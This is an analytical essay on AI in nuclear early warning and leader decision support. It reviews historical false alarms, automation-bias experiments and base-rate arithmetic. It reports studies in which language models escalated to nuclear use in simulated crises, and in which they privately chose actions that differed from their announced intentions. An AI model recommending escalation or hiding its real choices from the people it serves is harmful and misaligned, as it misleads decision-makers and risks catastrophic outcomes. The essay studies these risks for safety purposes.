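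On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system reported one US missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the computer was wrong and decided not to report an attack to his superiors, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Delegating Destruction*. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile plumes.

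In all three cases, people had a reason to doubt the machine that did not come from the machine's conclusion. The Americans could ask the sensor sites, and Petrov could ask himself whether such a small attack made sense. A modern version of A might remove some of these clues by combining all the sensor data into one label. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also notes that AI errors tend to look plausible. The changing numbers of 1980, by contrast, were obviously strange.

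Three good outcomes are weak evidence that people will usually catch a false alarm. Officers who caught only 37% of serious false alarms would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard, the record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Including the many smaller alarms that officers also dismissed would lower that limit, but those alarms were easier to dismiss. The sample is also biased toward good outcomes, because few people would have survived to record a false alarm that led to nuclear war.

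The record shows that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that a person with other evidence can stop the error. It contains much less evidence about leaders, because none of the three alarms required a president or a Soviet general secretary to decide anything. In 1995 an alarm over a Norwegian research rocket did reach President Yeltsin, who did not order a launch, but nobody has had to make that choice with AI software ranking the options.

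### When operators got it wrong

Operators have wrongly trusted an automated system in conventional war. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. In one, the system classified a British jet as a missile, and the crew fired. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice was to rely on the automated settings, so the organisation had encouraged its crews to trust the system.

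The opposite mistake can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. A rule that taught officers only to distrust AI would therefore not be enough, because they also need to know when to trust it.

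Kahn and colleagues also question the best-known recent example of rubber-stamping. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target proposed by Lavender were probably wrong, and that the number of errors reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the errors came more from the commanders' rules than from the reviewers' habits, and training reviewers to be sceptical would not have fixed the problem.

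### How likely an alarm is to be real

A leader who wants to check a warning needs to know how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the prior, or base rate. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, the warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

Over 100 million days there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms would be real, or just under 1%. The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

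P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

The manufacturer could truthfully say that this system detects 99% of attacks. A leader who heard "99%" in a 30-second briefing might mistake it for the chance that missiles were on their way, when the actual chance was about 1%.

The prior is much higher in a severe crisis. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real for three priors and three false-alarm rates, with the detection rate still at 99%.

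| Chance of a real attack that day | False alarm one day in 1,000 | One day in 10,000 | One day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (calm) | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 (tension) | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 (severe crisis) | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If the prior probability of an attack rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the same alarm goes from almost certainly false to probably real. But false alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when forces are moving, an enemy may be jamming sensors, and officers are using equipment in unusual ways. If false alarms became ten times as common, the alarm in the severe crisis would be real only half the time.

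Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack, because no one has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. Reasonable advisers could disagree about it by a factor of 100. A leader would therefore have to judge the enemy's intentions, and that political judgement can matter more than any sensor data. This is a good argument that the leader still makes the decision, provided A leaves the judgement to him.

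System A might not let the leader choose the prior, which is the estimate of how likely an attack was before the signal appeared. If its screen reads "attack, 91% likely", its engineers have already chosen a prior, perhaps years earlier, and the leader cannot see it. He might also raise the figure because of the current crisis when it already allowed for that crisis, and so count it twice. It would be better for System A to report how much more often its signal appears in a real attack than on an ordinary day. In the example, this ratio is 0.99 to 0.0001, or 9,900 to one, and the leader and his advisers could combine it with their own estimate of the enemy's intentions.

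They would also need to know whether a second warning was independent of the first. If a satellite and a radar each independently raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both would raise one on the same day once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would be real about 99% of the time even when relations were calm. But if A processed the data from both, a single fault in A could make both appear to report an attack. The 1979 error entered the system after the sensors, and officers caught it because they could contact the sensor sites directly.

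Few leaders could work this out for the first time with missiles apparently on the way. Staff could prepare a table like the one above in advance, test A's false-alarm rate under crisis conditions, and have leaders practise using the table.

### Experiments on people

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

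Participants changed their decisions in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it more, until they know enough to be more careful. The effect is modest and doesn't suggest that people simply obey a computer.

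The switching rate is also an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes people who rightly accepted good advice. Participants had got an average of only 2.65 of five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by following advice. The most persuasive adviser was a human analyst whom the researchers described as extensively trained. People therefore don't defer only to machines, and a president might defer to a confident general as readily as to B. But a weak ranking from B could do more damage than a weak briefing from one general, because the same software might advise everyone in the room.

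Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These estimates account for the cadets' better practice scores and greater knowledge of AI. The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

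Training may explain the difference, although the study cannot prove it. Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, so whatever protected them from bad advice did not help them when the advice was right. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. That is sensible, but A would also be described as well tested, since no state would put an untested classifier in its warning centre.

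Long experience with a good system may be more dangerous than the cadets' ten rounds with a mediocre one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets received wrong advice at random throughout the test, whereas an officer using A might go years without any. The experiment also could not test what happens when a machine fails to give a warning, as A would if it discarded signs of a real attack as noise.

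Schwartz and Horowitz studied how people respond to an enemy's automated nuclear launch system, not how people use a machine's advice. They first posted the study in May 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO strikes its forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would launch automatically.

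Among 800 members of the British public, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20%, compared with 10.9%). A second study, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, also found the first effect, but the effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

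The participants in the third study were 117 members of the UK Parliament, who are closer to real decision-makers than most volunteers. They thought nuclear use equally likely whether or not the threat was automatic, at about 39%, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

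These results suggest that a leader might gain something by deliberately giving up the decision, which bears on whether a rule against C is enough. They don't show whether a leader who keeps the decision would question A or B.

The experiment most relevant to an AI system that lists a leader's options may not have involved a machine. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, a blog post from Arithmetic of Compassion, reports that many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is explicitly among their options, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. The post gives no sample size, so this is only a lead to follow up. If the effect holds for leaders, such a system could heavily influence a decision by omitting an option, even if the leader studied every option it listed. One simple safeguard would be to require that the list always include waiting.

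People also make poor nuclear decisions without software. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) warns that emotion, mental shortcuts and small changes in context can distort leaders' choices about nuclear weapons. B should therefore be compared with a frightened president using a paper list rather than with a perfectly rational one.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises more often than they have tested people advised by the models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated in wargames between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China scenario. These early studies are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have replaced the models they tested.

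Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then privately chose an action that could differ from it. The choices ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally making a player's action more extreme, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen very high levels of escalation in both. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

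Time limits seemed to change GPT-5.2's choices. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a state that tested an advisory system only in slow, open-ended exercises could get a misleading picture of what the system would recommend during a missile attack.

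The games are not evidence of how B would behave, because playing a leader is a different task from advising one. Payne gave the models a character and a rival to beat, and every game had a winner. The games also left out the main safeguard in question, a human who can reject the machine's choice.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to B by asking eight models to recommend a course of action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers asked each model every version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

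In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for B than their aggressiveness. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may account for some of the disagreement, but a leader would want advice that did not depend on the order of a list. Seven of the eight models made nuclear recommendations most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues also cite, found that some models recommended a nuclear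 strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

A leader who saw a single ranking could not tell that another run might have put a different option first. The software could run the question many times and show how often each option came first, giving him a better reason to doubt a narrow result. But these were general-purpose models answering multiple-choice questions, and a military would presumably build and test B for its task. The results therefore show which faults to look for but not how common they would be in a real system.

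### The case that AI improves warning

Better software could catch some false alarms before they reached a human. A classifier trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have recognised the reflections that fooled Oko in 1983. In 1980, a program that compared the command posts' displays with the sensor data could have flagged the mismatch immediately. The 1979 alarm would have been harder to prevent, because the training scenario that caused it simulated a realistic attack, and a good classifier might have labelled it as real.

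Engineers can train A on real missile tests and space launches, which are common, whereas there are almost no nuclear crises from which B could learn. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that A helps less against an enemy with a small arsenal, which produces less data for officers to sort through. Faster detection would give the leader more time only if the procedure reserved that time for him, since a military could instead use the earlier warning to launch sooner.

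Raising any detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also increases the risk of missing faint or unusual signs of a real strike. A state that mainly fears a surprise attack might keep the threshold low and use AI to catch more real missiles. Its leaders could then face as many false alarms as before.

A more accurate system can also send the leader more false alarms if officers check its warnings less carefully. Suppose an old system raises 100 false alarms in a million days, and officers wrongly pass on 5% of them, so five reach the leader. If A raises only ten, but officers trust it so much that they pass on 90%, nine reach him. These numbers are also invented, but in general a tenfold cut in false alarms reduces the number that reach the leader as long as officers become less than ten times as likely to pass each one on.

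West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time when they could check it, which suggests the benefits of AI advice would usually outweigh the harm from following its mistakes. The evidence on very reliable machines makes this less certain. Poor transparency could also lead officers to trust the AI too little. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who thinks people would doubt opaque AI in nuclear control systems in an emergency. Officers who ignored the AI would lose its benefits, but they would be no worse off than before if they still had the raw data.

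### A study that could settle it

No published experiment appears to have tested how people use AI advice in a simulated nuclear crisis. A useful experiment would put serving warning officers in their own simulators for several weeks. Some would work without AI, some would see only the AI's label for each warning, and some would see the label and the raw sensor data. After a long run of correct labels, the AI would make one convincing mistake. The researchers would count how many officers passed the mistake on and how many rejected a later warning that was real.

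For B, the participants should be former ministers, senior advisers and others who have made decisions about the use of force. The researchers would randomly change which option B ranked first and keep everything else the same. The software would be making much of the decision if participants' choices followed the ranking, and the leader would be making it if their choices stayed the same. Half the participants should have six minutes and half two hours, to measure the effect of time pressure. Another group should get its ranking from a human adviser, to show whether the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine.

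The officer study is feasible because armed forces already train these crews in simulators, but a government might keep the results secret. It would need about 200 officers in each group to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 20% with reasonable confidence. Researchers would struggle to recruit that many leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 117 MPs for a short survey, and far fewer people have ever had to advise on or decide a nuclear response. Even a large study could only measure how such people behave when they know the missiles are not real.
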